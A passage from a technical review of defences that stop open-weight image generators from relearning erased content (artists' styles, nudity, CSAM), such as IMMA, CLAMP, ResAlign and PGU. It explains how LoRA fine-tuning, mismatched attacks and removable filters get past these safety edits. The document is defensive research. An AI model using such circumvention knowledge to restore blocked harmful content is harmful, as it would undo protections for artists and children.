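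IMMA helped less with nudity than with objects. After fine-tuning, the erased model without IMMA produced 60% fewer detections of nudity than the original Stable Diffusion. With IMMA, it produced 80% fewer, which is half as many detections as without it.

Immunization can also try to stop a model from learning content it never had, which erasure can't do. Zheng and Yeh tested this with ten harmless subjects, such as a particular chair or purse. The average SGR, measured with DINO, was 36.6 against Textual Inversion, which trains only the vector for a new word. It was 27.7 against DreamBooth with a LoRA adapter and 12.0 against ordinary DreamBooth. For the chair and a lighthouse, ordinary DreamBooth worked slightly better on the immunized model than on the unprotected one.

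Zheng and Yeh also checked the third requirement, that harmless fine-tuning still works. Immunization changed the results for other subjects less than for the blocked subject, so its effect was selective, but it may still have made the results for other subjects worse.

### Protecting several concepts at once

IMMA handles one concept at a time, but a developer who wants to protect living painters has hundreds of styles to cover. In one test, a model immunized with IMMA against Van Gogh's style gave no protection against Monet's or Picasso's. Zheng and Yeh (2024) propose a successor called MIMA in *Multi-concept Model Immunization through Differentiable Model Merging*.

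MIMA simulates a separate attack for each concept, which yields several slightly different models. It then merges them into one and changes the released weights to raise the merged model's error on all the concepts. MIMA merges the key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers by solving a least-squares problem much like UCE's, finding matrices that reproduce each attacked model's result on its own concept and otherwise stay close to the original. It averages the other weights. Because the merge has an exact formula, MIMA can calculate how any change to the released weights would affect the merged model.

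The main test used Stable Diffusion 1.4 with two or three painters' styles erased by UCE, and a LoRA adapter trained to restore them. Averaged over ten groups of painters and the three similarity measures, the SGR was 24.4 for MIMA, 13.4 for an extension of IMMA that changes only the key and value matrices, and 5.4 for another extension that pools all the pictures into one training set. Li, Wang and colleagues later measured a similar SGR of 20.8 for MIMA on four groups they chose themselves.

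The gap between the methods can look much smaller on another measure. For one group of three objects, a classifier recognised the relearned objects in 34.1% of images from the unprotected model, 0.7% with each of the two simpler methods and none with MIMA, so all three methods had effectively blocked the objects.

Two or three concepts are still far fewer than the 100 artists that UCE could erase with little loss, and immunization places greater demands on the same cross-attention layers.

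### Removing what an attacker could build on

IMMA runs a separate immunization for each kind of attack, such as DreamBooth or LoRA. Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) designed *GIFT* to avoid tailoring the protection to one kind. Like IMMA, it has two levels, but neither simulates an attack. One level trains the U-Net on safe pictures to keep the model useful. The other changes the cross-attention layers to damage the harmful concept, by raising the model's error on harmful pictures and pushing the network's internal signals towards random noise when it processes them.

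The second kind of damage is there because a model can fail to draw something while its inner layers still carry most of the information about it. Let $x$ be a harmful picture with its caption, $z$ the signals inside the network and $y$ the output. A standard result in information theory gives

$$I(x;z) \ge I(x;y)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If little information about the concept reaches $z$, little can reach $y$. The reverse does not hold, so spoiling the output alone can leave plenty inside for fine-tuning to reconnect. This is the difference between suppressing a concept and removing it.

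Abdalla and colleagues tested GIFT on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 26 objects, ten painting styles and explicit content. With ESD alone, the model had regained Van Gogh's style by step 100 of fine-tuning. GIFT blocked the style completely until about step 600. After that, the model began to reproduce the fine-tuning pictures, which are of little use to an attacker who already has them, but it did not regain the general ability to apply the style. When prompted for a cat in Van Gogh's style, it produced an image resembling one of the fine-tuning paintings, with no cat.

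IMMA resisted fine-tuning more strongly in the same test, and the model it protected produced noise throughout, but it also damaged the model's ability to generate and learn safe subjects. GIFT's results on harmful objects generally fell between IMMA's and those of an undefended model, while its images of safe subjects stayed close to the undefended model's. Abdalla and colleagues describe this as a deliberate compromise. They also tried a LoRA attack, which GIFT had not been trained to resist, and report that the erased content did not return.

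After another 1,000 steps of training on a harmless prompt about a barn and mountains, the immunized model drew safe subjects better and also became more resistant to relearning explicit content. The added resistance conflicts with most of the evidence on harmless fine-tuning, and the researchers leave the explanation to later work.

GIFT also handles only one concept at a time and needs a representative set of the images it is meant to block. Such a set is easy to collect for a painter's style, but a developer may be unable to hold one for illegal material.

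### Slowing the attacker down

Another approach is to slow down harmful training. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* notes that the field had no precise definition of an immunized model and proposes one for linear models, based on the condition number. This is the ratio of the loss's largest curvature to its smallest. Plain gradient descent must take steps small enough for the direction of largest curvature, so when the ratio is large, it makes slow progress in the direction of smallest curvature. In the simplest case, reducing the error in that direction to 1% of its initial value takes about 44 steps at a condition number of 10 and about 460 at 100. The method raises the condition number for the harmful task and keeps it low for other tasks.

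If a defense only slows fine-tuning, an attacker can train for longer. Sarker, Ibn Abdul Hakim and colleagues (2026) make this objection to earlier methods in *Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics*. Those methods either shape the loss near the starting point or simulate only a few of the attacker's steps, while real users run thousands. The paper's method, CLAMP, is designed to make each of the attacker's updates smaller than the one before.

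If every update is at most $c$ times the size of the last, with $c$ below 1, then after an update of size $u$ all later updates together can move the weights no further than

$$cu + c^2u + c^3u + \dots = \frac{c}{1-c}\,u$$

With $c = 0.9$, that is nine times the last update, however long the attacker trains. This lets CLAMP estimate the attacker's total progress from a short simulation and adjust the released weights to reduce that progress.

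Shrinking the steps alone would not be enough, since successful training also slows down as it approaches its goal. CLAMP therefore also makes the loss curve sharply along the directions that harmful training follows. It measures the curvature only along those directions, which avoids computing a matrix with a row and a column for each of the model's hundreds of millions of weights. The updates shrink only within a local region, so an attacker who leaves that region is no longer limited.

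Sarker and colleagues report that CLAMP withstood long fine-tuning in image classifiers, image generators and language models, and kept the models useful. Li, Wang and colleagues compared it with IMMA on five painters' styles. They tested each method under its original conditions, against the attacker its developers had planned for. The table gives the average SGR.

| Painter | IMMA | CLAMP |
|---|---|---|
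| Van Gogh | 17.6 | 18.4 |
| Tyler Edlin | 18.6 | 40.1 |
| Kilian Eng | 21.8 | 21.5 |
| Thomas Kinkade | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Kelly McKernan | 23.6 | 37.2 |

CLAMP was clearly stronger for three painters and about the same for Van Gogh and Kilian Eng. Even in its best result, about 60% of the similarity remained.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tests BECON, a newer method of this kind, on the language model Llama 2. In its main setting, a company fine-tunes the model on a customer's data, a fifth of which is harmful. The paper reports both how often the fine-tuned model gives harmful answers and how well it learned the customer's task, so a defence can't score well simply by preventing all learning. But a company that does the fine-tuning itself has far more control than a developer who has published the weights.

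### Erasure designed to survive later training

Related methods are designed to keep fine-tuning from undoing the erasure. They mainly address harmless fine-tuning, although some also cover deliberate relearning.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, trace the problem to what erasure methods optimise. ESD and its successors make the model safe at its current weights, but pay no attention to nearby weights, where a user's training may take it. Their method, ResAlign, minimises

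$$L_{harm}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta) + \beta\,\big[L_{harm}(\theta_{FT}) - L_{harm}(\theta)\big]$$

$L_{harm}$ is high when the model is good at producing harmful pictures, and $R$ measures how far its ordinary output has drifted from the original model's. $\theta_{FT}$ are the weights after simulated fine-tuning, so the bracket measures how much harm fine-tuning brings back. The constants $\lambda$ and $\beta$ weight the last two terms.

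The bracket is difficult to minimise because $\theta_{FT}$ is the product of many training steps. ResAlign replaces those steps with a single problem, known as a Moreau envelope. It looks for weights $w$ that fit the new pictures well without moving far from $\theta$:

$$\theta_{FT} \approx \arg\min_{w}\; L_{FT}(w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\|w-\theta\|^2$$

At the solution, the pull of the new pictures balances the pull back towards $\theta$. This gives an equation linking $\theta_{FT}$ to $\theta$, which the program can use to work out how a change in the released weights would shift the fine-tuned ones without recording every fine-tuning step.

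ResAlign also varies the simulated user's dataset, fine-tuning method and settings, whereas IMMA is designed against one attacker. Li, Gu and colleagues report that ResAlign kept models safer than earlier erasure methods across a wide range of fine-tuning runs, even when some of the new data was harmful or an attacker adapted to the defence. In the same tests, an earlier defence designed to separate clean from harmful data inside the model improved only slightly on ordinary erasure and made harmless pictures noticeably worse.

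Meta-Unlearning also simulates an attack, but it changes the model so that fine-tuning to recover the erased concept makes the model lose related harmless concepts, which spoils the result. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* argues that an innocent user could also trigger this loss, because the method can't distinguish malicious users from legitimate ones.

That paper proposes an additional treatment, PGU, for models that have already had a concept erased. The developer first picks harmless concepts that look like the erased one. For golf balls, these included ping-pong balls, pearls, marbles and eggs. The program records the inputs that reach each layer when the model draws these things, and finds the main directions in which those inputs vary. It then continues training for 100 steps but removes the part of each update that acts along those directions. If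 $\Delta W$ is the total change to a layer and $r$ is an input along the protected directions, then $\Delta W\,r = 0$, so

$$(W+\Delta W)\,r = Wr$$

The layer therefore responds to such inputs exactly as it did before the treatment.

The mathematics doesn't support the paper's further claim that this guarantees later fine-tuning cannot undo the erasure. The restriction applies only to the developer's 100 steps, and a user's later training can change the layer in any direction. PGU might still help for a more limited reason, similar to the one suggested for UCE. Ordinary training changes a layer only along the inputs that the new pictures send it, so if those inputs lie along the protected directions, the user's training will not touch the changes PGU made in the other directions. Pictures of the erased concept would probably reach those other directions, so this gives no reason to expect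 protection against deliberate relearning.

The researchers fine-tuned the treated models on ten harmless subjects in turn, starting with the ones closest to the erased concept. A concept counted as restored once a classifier recognised it in at least 30% of images and its CLIP score had nearly returned to the original model's. The table shows results for both defences applied on top of ESD-u, with checkpoints numbered from 0 to 9.

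| | ESD-u alone | With PGU | With Meta-Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh restored at checkpoint | 6 | never | 7 |
| Highest share of Van Gogh images | 71.4% | 28.6% | 35.2% |
| Golf ball restored at checkpoint | 1 | 4 | never |
| Highest share of golf ball images | 75.0% | 40.0% | 22.5% |
| Time to apply | – | about 6 minutes | about 2 hours |
| Graphics memory needed | – | about 12 GB | over 40 GB |

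The paper concludes that PGU is better for styles and Meta-Unlearning for objects. The difference is clearer for golf balls than for Van Gogh, where it is less decisive than "never" suggests because 28.6% and 35.2% fall just either side of the 30% threshold. Both defences still cut the peak share of Van Gogh images by at least half compared with ESD-u alone.

How well PGU worked depended on choices a developer would have to make in advance. Protecting too few or too many directions let Van Gogh's style return at checkpoint 8. Choosing other sports balls, which are related to golf balls in meaning but look less like them, made golf balls return at checkpoint 2 instead of 4. With ESD-x, golf balls returned at checkpoint 4 regardless of the settings.

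PGU also can't protect an erasure that has already failed. UCE left golf balls in 80% of the images before any fine-tuning, and the share rose to 95% afterwards with or without PGU. In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, UCE cut golf balls to 1% in the same version of Stable Diffusion, so a developer can't rely on published results and has to check each erasure before trying to protect it.

### When the real attacker is a different one

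A developer has to choose the simulated attacker before release, but the real attacker chooses how to fine-tune afterwards, with access to the finished model. In November 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues tested how much this matters for IMMA, MIMA, CLAMP and the condition-number method. They compared immunized models with unprotected ones fine-tuned in the same way, so that they would not mistake a generally more effective attack for a failure of immunization.

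Protection fell substantially whenever the attacker differed from the simulated one. On image generators, the SGR often dropped by more than half, and in some cases the immunized model relearned the blocked style at least as well as the unprotected model did. For example, IMMA's SGR for Kelly McKernan's style fell from 23.6 to slightly below zero. MIMA's SGR, which had averaged 20.8 against the expected attacker, could also fall below zero. The researchers saw the same weakness in image classifiers and language models.

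In two further experiments, the immunization took account of the kind of difference that had caused the earlier failure, but neither experiment restored the protection. This is more serious than the first result because it suggests that developers can't fix the problem simply by adding each newly discovered attack to the simulation.

Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that existing immunization cannot reliably protect released models, and that published scores may give a false sense of security. Chris Thomas is an author of both this evaluation and the CLAMP paper, so rivalry between research groups doesn't explain the criticism. The evidence supports their conclusion for the methods they tested, but they did not test GIFT, ResAlign, Meta-Unlearning or PGU. ResAlign's varied simulations and GIFT's lack of a simulated attacker might make them less dependent on guessing the attack correctly,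 but that needs the same kind of independent test.

### The case for raising the cost

The best argument for immunization is that it can be useful without stopping every attacker. Many people who fine-tune image models follow a popular guide and keep its default settings, which a developer can find out. When the attacker fine-tuned the way the developer expected, IMMA cut the share of images showing relearned objects from 45.5% to 2.2%. Someone who gets only noise from a method that works on every other model may well give up, or never learn why it failed. A more persistent person has to experiment, which takes skill and time that a count of training steps doesn't measure.

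Immunizing a model with PGU also takes minutes, while filtering the training data means training a new model from scratch. Immunization may most help people who fine-tune on harmless data, since they have no reason to look for a way around it.

GIFT resisted fine-tuning for about 600 steps, whereas ESD had failed by 100. If 100 steps take five minutes, 600 take half an hour, and the extra 25 minutes is far less than the roughly 20 years that Creţu and colleagues' standard calls for. The differences that defeated the four methods in the November 2026 evaluation did not take the attacker much effort either.

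Immunization can therefore be worthwhile for a developer who has never published the unprotected model, wants to block a few well-defined concepts, and can check that the rest of the model still works. It can discourage casual attempts to retrain the blocked concepts and may reduce accidents. It is a poor basis for releasing a model that would be dangerous if even one capable person removed the protection, because that person can share the resulting adapter with everyone else.

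## How safety changes as the rank rises

A higher rank lets an adapter change the model's weights in more directions, so it could cancel more of a safety edit. But adapters often leave much of their rank unused, and a single direction can be enough to bring back a style, so linear algebra alone can't show how much the rank matters. Two studies measured its effect directly, one with harmless fine-tuning and one with deliberate relearning of painting styles. In both, safety got worse at each higher rank. The effect was moderate, and neither study isolated the rank from other factors that can change with it.

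### Harmless fine-tuning at ranks 4, 8 and 16

Alam and colleagues repeated SPQR's LoRA test at three ranks for four of their safety methods. The robustness score $R$ is 0.5 when fine-tuning leaves the share of harmful images unchanged, and it falls as that share rises. Inverting the formula for $R$ gives the change in percentage points:

$$\Delta h = \ln\frac{1-R}{R}$$

The table shows both figures for Stable Diffusion 1.5. A plus sign means more harmful images after fine-tuning than before.

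| Method | R at rank 4 | R at rank 8 | R at rank 16 | Change at rank 4 | Change at rank 8 | Change at rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | 0.194 | 0.087 | 0.061 | +1.4 | +2.4 | +2.7 |
| SPM | 0.742 | 0.571 | 0.398 | −1.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| UCE | 0.923 | 0.819 | 0.671 | −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.7 |
| ESD | 0.981 | 0.942 | 0.867 | −3.9 | −2.8 | −1.9 |

Every method's score fell at each step up in rank. The same happened on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and on SDXL, a larger model in the same family, so all 24 steps went the same way, which random variation would be very unlikely to produce.

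The conversion changes which method looks most sensitive to the rank. $R$ changes quickly near 0.5 and slowly near 0 and 1, so between rank 4 and rank 16 SPM's score fell by 0.34 and ESD's by only 0.11. But harmful output rose more for ESD, by 2.1 percentage points compared with 1.5 for SPM. Across all four methods and three models, raising the rank from 4 to 16 increased harmful output by between 1.2 and 2.3 points.

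These sizes depend on the units of $h$. The paper defines its safety score as $1 - h/100$, so $h$ runs up to 100 and $\Delta h$ is in percentage points. If $h$ were a fraction, nine of the twelve scores in the table would be impossible. The direction of the change depends only on whether $R$ is above or below 0.5, not on the units.

The paper's claim that higher ranks "amplify safety degradation" fits AdvUnlearn, and SPM once the rank reaches 16, but not UCE or ESD. The UCE and ESD models produced fewer harmful images after fine-tuning than before it at every rank, although the improvement was smaller at higher ranks.

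Alam and colleagues attribute the trend to "inertia", meaning that a low-rank adapter changes too little of the model to disturb its safety features. If inertia were the only factor, the smallest adapter would change the model's behavior least, with $R$ near 0.5. AdvUnlearn fits this, since its harmful output rises further as the rank grows, but ESD's largest change came at rank 4 and its smallest at rank 16. An adapter of rank zero changes nothing, so ESD's harmful output would have to drop steeply somewhere below rank 4 and then climb back as the rank increases.

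Two simultaneous effects may explain this. Training on ordinary photographs may make a model's pictures tamer in general, which might take only a few directions, while undoing the erasure might take more. This guess would be easy to check by fine-tuning the original, unprotected model at the same three ranks, since any fall in its harmful output would have nothing to do with erasure.

The paper also suggests that the methods differ because the safety mechanisms of AdvUnlearn and SPM are local and fragile, while those of UCE and ESD are spread through many layers, where a small adapter can't disturb them much. This explanation doesn't fit UCE, whose low-rank edits change only the cross-attention layers.

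The exact sizes of the falls are uncertain for two further reasons. First, SPQR's robustness and safety scores for SalUn conflict. The falls in the table above are at least possible, since the safety scores imply that 6.4% of ESD's images and 7.4% of UCE's were harmful before fine-tuning. Second, the detectors wrongly flagged 10% of safe images in the human check, so a shift of one or two points could come from a change in false alarms, for instance if a higher-rank adapter draws people more clearly. Such a change might also alter the order of the ranks, which the conflict between scores does not affect.

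### Painting styles at ranks 4 to 32

Li, Wang and colleagues measured how well two immunization methods, IMMA and CLAMP, kept Stable Diffusion 1.4 from relearning two painters' styles at four adapter ranks. The table gives the SGR, the percentage by which immunization lowers what fine-tuning achieves, so a lower number means weaker protection. The ± values are standard deviations over random seeds.

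| Method and painter | Rank 4 | Rank 8 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMMA, Van Gogh | 17.6 ± 2.6 | 14.8 ± 4.1 | 10.9 ± 3.8 | 8.7 ± 2.3 |
| IMMA, Kelly McKernan | 23.6 ± 0.4 | 18.0 ± 3.9 | 17.4 ± 3.0 | 13.2 ± 3.4 |
| CLAMP, Van Gogh | 18.4 ± 1.1 | 18.2 ± 5.2 | 14.6 ± 2.2 | 11.0 ± 2.9 |
| CLAMP, Kelly McKernan | 37.2 ± 0.7 | 36.8 ± 1.5 | 34.6 ± 2.5 | 29.7 ± 1.7 |

IMMA lost about half of its protection for Van Gogh's style as the rank rose from 4 to 32. The immunized model's imitations were about 82% as similar to his style as the unprotected model's at rank 4, and about 91% as similar at rank 32. CLAMP lost only a fifth of its protection for McKernan's style.

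Most of the individual steps are too small to trust, because in ten of the twelve the difference between neighbouring ranks is smaller than the combined spread of the two results. The overall drop from rank 4 to rank 32 is more reliable. It is 2.4 to 4 times the combined spread in each row, and every step was in the same direction.

This comparison has an advantage over SPQR's because the researchers also retrained the unprotected model at each rank. If a larger adapter simply imitated painters better, both models would improve, and much of that improvement would cancel out of the ratio. The ratio can still fall either because the immunized model learned the style better or because the unprotected one learned it worse. For some other training choices, Li, Wang and colleagues also report the similarities themselves, and most of the change there came from the immunized model. For rank, they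 report only the SGR, so the same explanation is likely but unproven.

Other ordinary training choices weakened the protection at least as much as the rank did, so a developer who prepared only for high-rank adapters would be addressing just one of many such factors.

The results for immunized models are also hard to interpret because IMMA and CLAMP both prepared the models for an attacker with a rank-4 adapter. Raising the rank in this test also increased the mismatch between the expected attacker and the real one, and either change could explain the decline in protection. Fine-tuning at rank 1 or 2 would help distinguish the two explanations. If protection also weakened there, the cause would be the mismatch and not the extra directions. Immunizing against a rank-32 attacker and then testing at rank 4 would be another way to check.

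### What else may have changed with the rank

The scaling factor alpha is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Alam and colleagues give a default alpha of 16 for their default rank of 8, but don't say whether they kept it at 16 for the other ranks. Li, Wang and colleagues don't give alpha for their image models.

How much this matters depends on the training algorithm. With plain gradient descent and a fixed alpha, a higher rank has a weaker first effect on the output. But Alam and colleagues trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, which scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its own gradient. In the first step, every entry of $B$ therefore moves up or down by about the same amount $\eta$, however large or small its gradient is. $B$ starts at zero, so for the same input $x$ each output of the adapter then changes by about

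$$\frac{\alpha}{r}\;\eta\sum_{k=1}^{r}|a_k^T x|$$

where $a_k^T$ is row $k$ of $A$. If the rows start at similar sizes, the sum grows in proportion to $r$ and cancels the $r$ underneath alpha. What remains is proportional to alpha alone.

If Alam and colleagues left alpha at 16, training began at about the same strength for all three ranks, and the comparison is reasonably fair. If they kept alpha at twice the rank, training began four times as strong for the rank-16 adapter as for the rank-4 adapter. In that case, the trend in the scores could come from stronger training as much as from the extra directions a higher rank adds. The same doubt applies to the painting-style results, where the highest rank was eight times the lowest.

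Both studies also gave every rank the same learning rate and the same amount of training, but a larger adapter may learn more in the same time. If the rank-16 adapter learned the new photographs better than the rank-4 one, it might have lost more safety only because it had learned more. In that case, stopping it earlier would have given the same result as choosing rank 4. To separate the effect of rank from the effect of learning more, a study would have to compare adapters of different ranks when they have learned the new task equally well.

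The painting test has a related weakness. Its SGR averages five checkpoints taken during fine-tuning, so it mixes how fast a model relearns a style with how well it finally imitates it. A model with a higher rank might relearn Van Gogh's style sooner without imitating it any better in the end.

The tests also cover a narrow range of ranks. SPQR's rank test covers 4 to 16, and the painting test covers 4 to 32 on only two painters. Neither covers rank 1, where a safety edit might be hardest to reverse, or rank 128. SPQR's rank test also has no error bars. The only hint of how much its results vary is that ESD's score at rank 8 is 0.942 in the rank comparison but 0.950 in the paper's main LoRA results. After conversion, the difference is about 0.16 percentage points, which is much smaller than the trend, and it could equally be a copying mistake rather than real variation.

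### Does a higher rank make better pictures?

Two studies suggest that a higher rank often improves image quality very little, which matters if it also reduces safety.

*Understanding LoRA Rank Trade-offs in Diffusion Model Fine-Tuning* tested five ranks on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel images of things such as cats and trucks. The main model was a U-Net, and the researchers repeated part of the test with twice as much training and with a small transformer. The table gives the FID, where lower is better.

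| Rank | U-Net, 10 epochs | U-Net, 20 epochs | Transformer, 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 131.4 | – | – |
| 4 | 124.1 | 130.9 | 383.2 |
| 8 | 124.2 | 132.3 | 387.8 |
| 16 | 132.3 | 131.4 | 402.0 |
| 32 | 131.6 | – | – |

The paper recommends ranks 4 and 8, but the second column of its results casts doubt on that advice. Doubling the training made rank 4 worse by about 7 points and rank 8 worse by about 8, changes as large as the biggest gap between ranks in the first column. The advantage of ranks 4 and 8 may therefore be little more than noise. The models were also undertrained, as the researchers say, and far smaller than Stable Diffusion. It is safer to conclude that ranks above 8 brought no clear gain under these settings.

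In the transformer, rank 16 had the lowest final training error but the worst picture quality, as measured by FID. The comparison at equal learning suggested above could therefore give different results depending on whether a study measures learning by training error or by picture quality.

In *Quantitative Comparison of Fine-Tuning Techniques for Pretrained Latent Diffusion Models*, Debuysère, Trouvé and colleagues (2025) taught SDXL, a full-size model, the much harder task of producing radar images of the ground, using 100,000 examples. They trained the whole U-Net and put LoRA adapters on the two text encoders, at ranks 8, 64, 128 and 256. To test whether the images matched their prompts, they had a specially trained CLIP model order 16 captions for each image by how well they fit. The correct caption's average position was 1.61 at rank 8 and between 1.70 and 1.77 at the higher ranks.

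Debuysère and colleagues conclude that a low rank better preserves the link between words and pictures, but the differences are small. If each average covers all 330 test pictures, every difference is within two standard errors, based on the variances they report. On another measure, which compares the brightness of real and generated images, ranks 64 and 256 did slightly better than rank 8. The adapters were also only part of the fine-tuning, since all the U-Net's weights could change.

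They kept alpha at half the rank to vary the adapter's capacity without changing the size of its updates. This holds the multiplier $\alpha/r$ constant, but the updates still grow with rank because each is a sum of more terms. By the calculation above, the rank-256 adapter's first step under Adam would be 32 times as large as the rank-8 adapter's. Even so, the results changed surprisingly little.

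Neither study measured safety, and SPQR's rank test doesn't report picture quality, so the trade-off between safety and quality has to be inferred from different models and tasks. With that caution, someone adapting a generator for harmless use probably loses little picture quality by choosing rank 4 or 8. Ren and colleagues' style results also support this, since their rank-1 adapters matched painters' styles at least as well as their rank-64 ones.

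### The ranks people actually use

Africa and colleagues could read the rank of 91.5% of the 63,288 shared adapters in their survey. The table compares those ranks with those used in the two safety tests.

| Rank | Share of adapters | SPQR | Painting styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or lower | 4.8% | no | no |
| 4 | 17.5% | yes | yes |
| 8 | 3.3% | yes | yes |
| 16 | 47.4% | yes | yes |
| 32 | 14.8% | no | yes |
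| 64 | 5.2% | no | no |
| 128 | 1.7% | no | no |
| Other | 5.3% | no | no |

The tests cover the ranks of most adapters people use. SPQR's three ranks account for 68% of the adapters, and the painting test's four ranks account for 83%.

But SPQR's main LoRA results, including its finding that LoRA generally does less damage than full fine-tuning, use its default of rank 8, which only about one adapter in thirty has. UCE and SPM already do worse with LoRA at rank 8 than under full fine-tuning, and the gap widens at rank 16, by far the most common rank. UCE scores 0.942 under full fine-tuning, 0.819 at rank 8 and 0.671 at rank 16, while SPM scores 0.684, 0.571 and 0.398. ESD still scores higher with LoRA at rank 16 than under full fine-tuning, at 0.867 compared with 0.684.

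The match is much worse for the models. FLUX is the base of 69% of the adapters whose base model the survey could identify. SDXL accounts for 18.5%, and Stable Diffusion 1.5, the source of the SPQR figures above, for only 4%. Neither safety test varied the rank on FLUX. Its weight matrices are wider, so a given rank covers a smaller fraction of each one, and there is no good reason to assume that the numbers apply to FLUX.

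### The rank of a developer's own adapter

Papers on concept erasure often mention rank too, but usually the rank of an adapter that the developer trains to suppress a concept. Raising that rank gives the developer more capacity to erase the concept. It is easy to confuse with the rank a user later chooses for fine-tuning, but the two are separate.

*Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* shows how a developer can use a low rank to limit side effects. Its method, SuPLoRA, erases related things together, such as macaws and bald eagles, and tries to leave the model able to draw birds in general. It fixes the adapter's matrix $A$ in advance and trains only $B$. If an ordinary training step would have changed the weights by $\Delta W$, the same step now changes them by

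$$\Delta W\,A^T A$$

leaving the multiplier aside. When the rows of $A$ have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, $A^T A$ keeps only the part of an input that lies along those $r$ rows. The developer chooses rows at right angles to the inputs that stand for "bird". For any such input $x$, $Ax$ is zero, so the adapter adds nothing to the output no matter how long the training lasts.

Giving the developer's erasure a higher rank lets it respond to more kinds of input and leaves fewer directions it can't change. The higher rank doesn't restrict a user, whose own adapter can respond to any input.

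*UnHype* (Wójcik, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) uses a second network to generate an erasing LoRA adapter from the prompt's CLIP vector each time someone enters a prompt. For a forbidden concept, the adapter steers the model towards something else, so a request for a cat might produce a forest. The adapter's weights are close to zero when the concept is permitted. One such network was used to erase 100 celebrities at once, and a classifier recognised them in only 0.46% of the images.

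The method also resisted adversarial prompts well, with two kinds of attack on an erased version of Stable Diffusion succeeding on 0% and about 1% of prompts. But those attacks did not alter the model's files. Because the adapter depends on the prompt, a developer can't merge it permanently into the weights, and a user who has the files can leave out the second network. For an open-weight model, UnHype is therefore closer to a removable filter than to a permanent edit, whatever the rank of its adapters.

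There is little evidence so far that developers can force users to train a high-rank adapter by making a high-rank edit, even though exactly reversing an edit takes an adapter of at least the same rank. UCE's low-rank edits held up well under harmless fine-tuning. ESD's edit to erase Van Gogh's style had no limit on its rank, yet a rank-4 adapter undid most of the erasure.

### Would a limit on rank work as a safeguard?

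A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can refuse to train adapters above a low rank, such as 4. By SPQR's figures, lowering the rank from 16 to 4 would prevent one or two harmful images per hundred on prompts that tend to produce them. That reduction is worth having if image quality doesn't suffer, and the studies of image quality suggest it suffers little.

The choice of safety method matters more than the adapter's rank. At rank 16, AdvUnlearn's harmful output rose by 2.7 points, while UCE's fell by 0.7. Even at rank 4, AdvUnlearn did worse than UCE at rank 16. A company that strictly limited rank but picked a weak method would have a less safe model than one that picked a strong method and allowed higher ranks, and both would still need to test the finished model.

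A limit on rank would also have to account for how ranks combine across layers and adapters, not just the rank in an adapter's settings. An adapter usually changes dozens of matrices, and Zeng and Lee's result for chains of layers shows that their ranks can add up. Merging adapters also adds their ranks, so four rank-4 adapters on the same matrix can amount to one of rank 16. A company that repeatedly trains a model for the same customer would therefore need to track the total rank.

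A limit on rank seems nearly useless against a customer who wants to restore erased content. It could work only if restoring that content required a higher rank than learning something new and permitted. There is no sign of that, and some reason to expect the opposite, since much of a suppressed style is still in the model. Rank 4 was enough to undo most of the erasures of Van Gogh's style, and a model trained without paintings learned painting styles at rank 1. A limit low enough to prevent restoration would probably make the service useless for honest customers.

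When a model's weights are public, whoever trains the adapter chooses its rank, and nobody else can limit it. A higher rank takes little extra compute. In the CIFAR-10 study, rank 32 needed about 1% more time and memory than rank 2.

The makers of training software have some influence, though. Two programs account for about two-thirds of the adapters in Africa and colleagues' survey, and the heavy concentration at rank 16 probably reflects default settings more than deliberate choice. If a program lowered its default from 16 to 4, users could still choose a higher rank, and some harmless users might avoid weakening the model's safety without noticing. Before anyone recommends the change for safety reasons, researchers should repeat the rank test on FLUX with several seeds and report alpha.

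## Screening and altering adapters that people share

Nobody can control how a person trains an adapter at home, but people who want to share one usually upload it to a hosting site. The site can then inspect, refuse or change the file, whereas the model's developer lost the chance to intervene when it released the weights. Researchers have begun to study how sites can screen and alter adapters.

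A site can't rely on an adapter's description to learn what it does, because the uploader writes the description. Of the adapters that Africa and colleagues surveyed, 21% had detailed training records, and another 45% had records of little more than the base model, the length of training and one trigger word. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluation without Generation* that creators often label adapters specialized for sexual content as safe for work.

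Testing an adapter by generating images is slow and can harm the people who review the images. Generating child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is also illegal in the United States and several other countries, whatever the tester's purpose. Two groups have therefore developed ways to recognise a harmful adapter without generating images.

### How many adapters people share

Civitai, a large hosting site for image models, reports that users published 320,300 models and other resources there in 2024, or about 26,700 a month. The company had 22 employees, and its users downloaded such files 291.4 million times that year and trained 445,600 LoRA adapters with the site's tools.

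RunPod, which supplies the computing power for that training, quotes a Civitai engineer who counted 868,069 adapters in a single month, nearly twice Civitai's total for 2024. RunPod published the figure in marketing material and didn't specify the month, so training may have grown very fast or the two companies may have counted different things. Many of these adapters never become public.

Known cases of adapters built to produce CSAM are rare by comparison. Thorn (2025), a child-safety organisation that collects progress reports from AI companies, lists 183 such models that Civitai hosted and later removed. Civitai said in October 2024 that it had blocked over 400 attempted uploads and was removing 5 to 10 problematic models a month. Thorn did not verify these figures. They probably understate the problem, because as of January 2025 Civitai was still not assessing new models for child safety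 before hosting them.

### What the 1.5 million reports count

Articles on this subject often cite a jump in reports connected with generative AI to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the US clearinghouse for suspected child sexual exploitation. NCMEC received 4,700 of these reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, Zewe's article for MIT News, wrongly describes the 2025 figure as reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

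According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, more than 1.1 million of those reports came from Amazon, which had scanned pictures and videos from the public web before training its AI models on them. Amazon says its staff later reviewed 1,098,047 such reports and retracted the 99.60% they found to be false alarms, leaving 4,376 confirmed cases.

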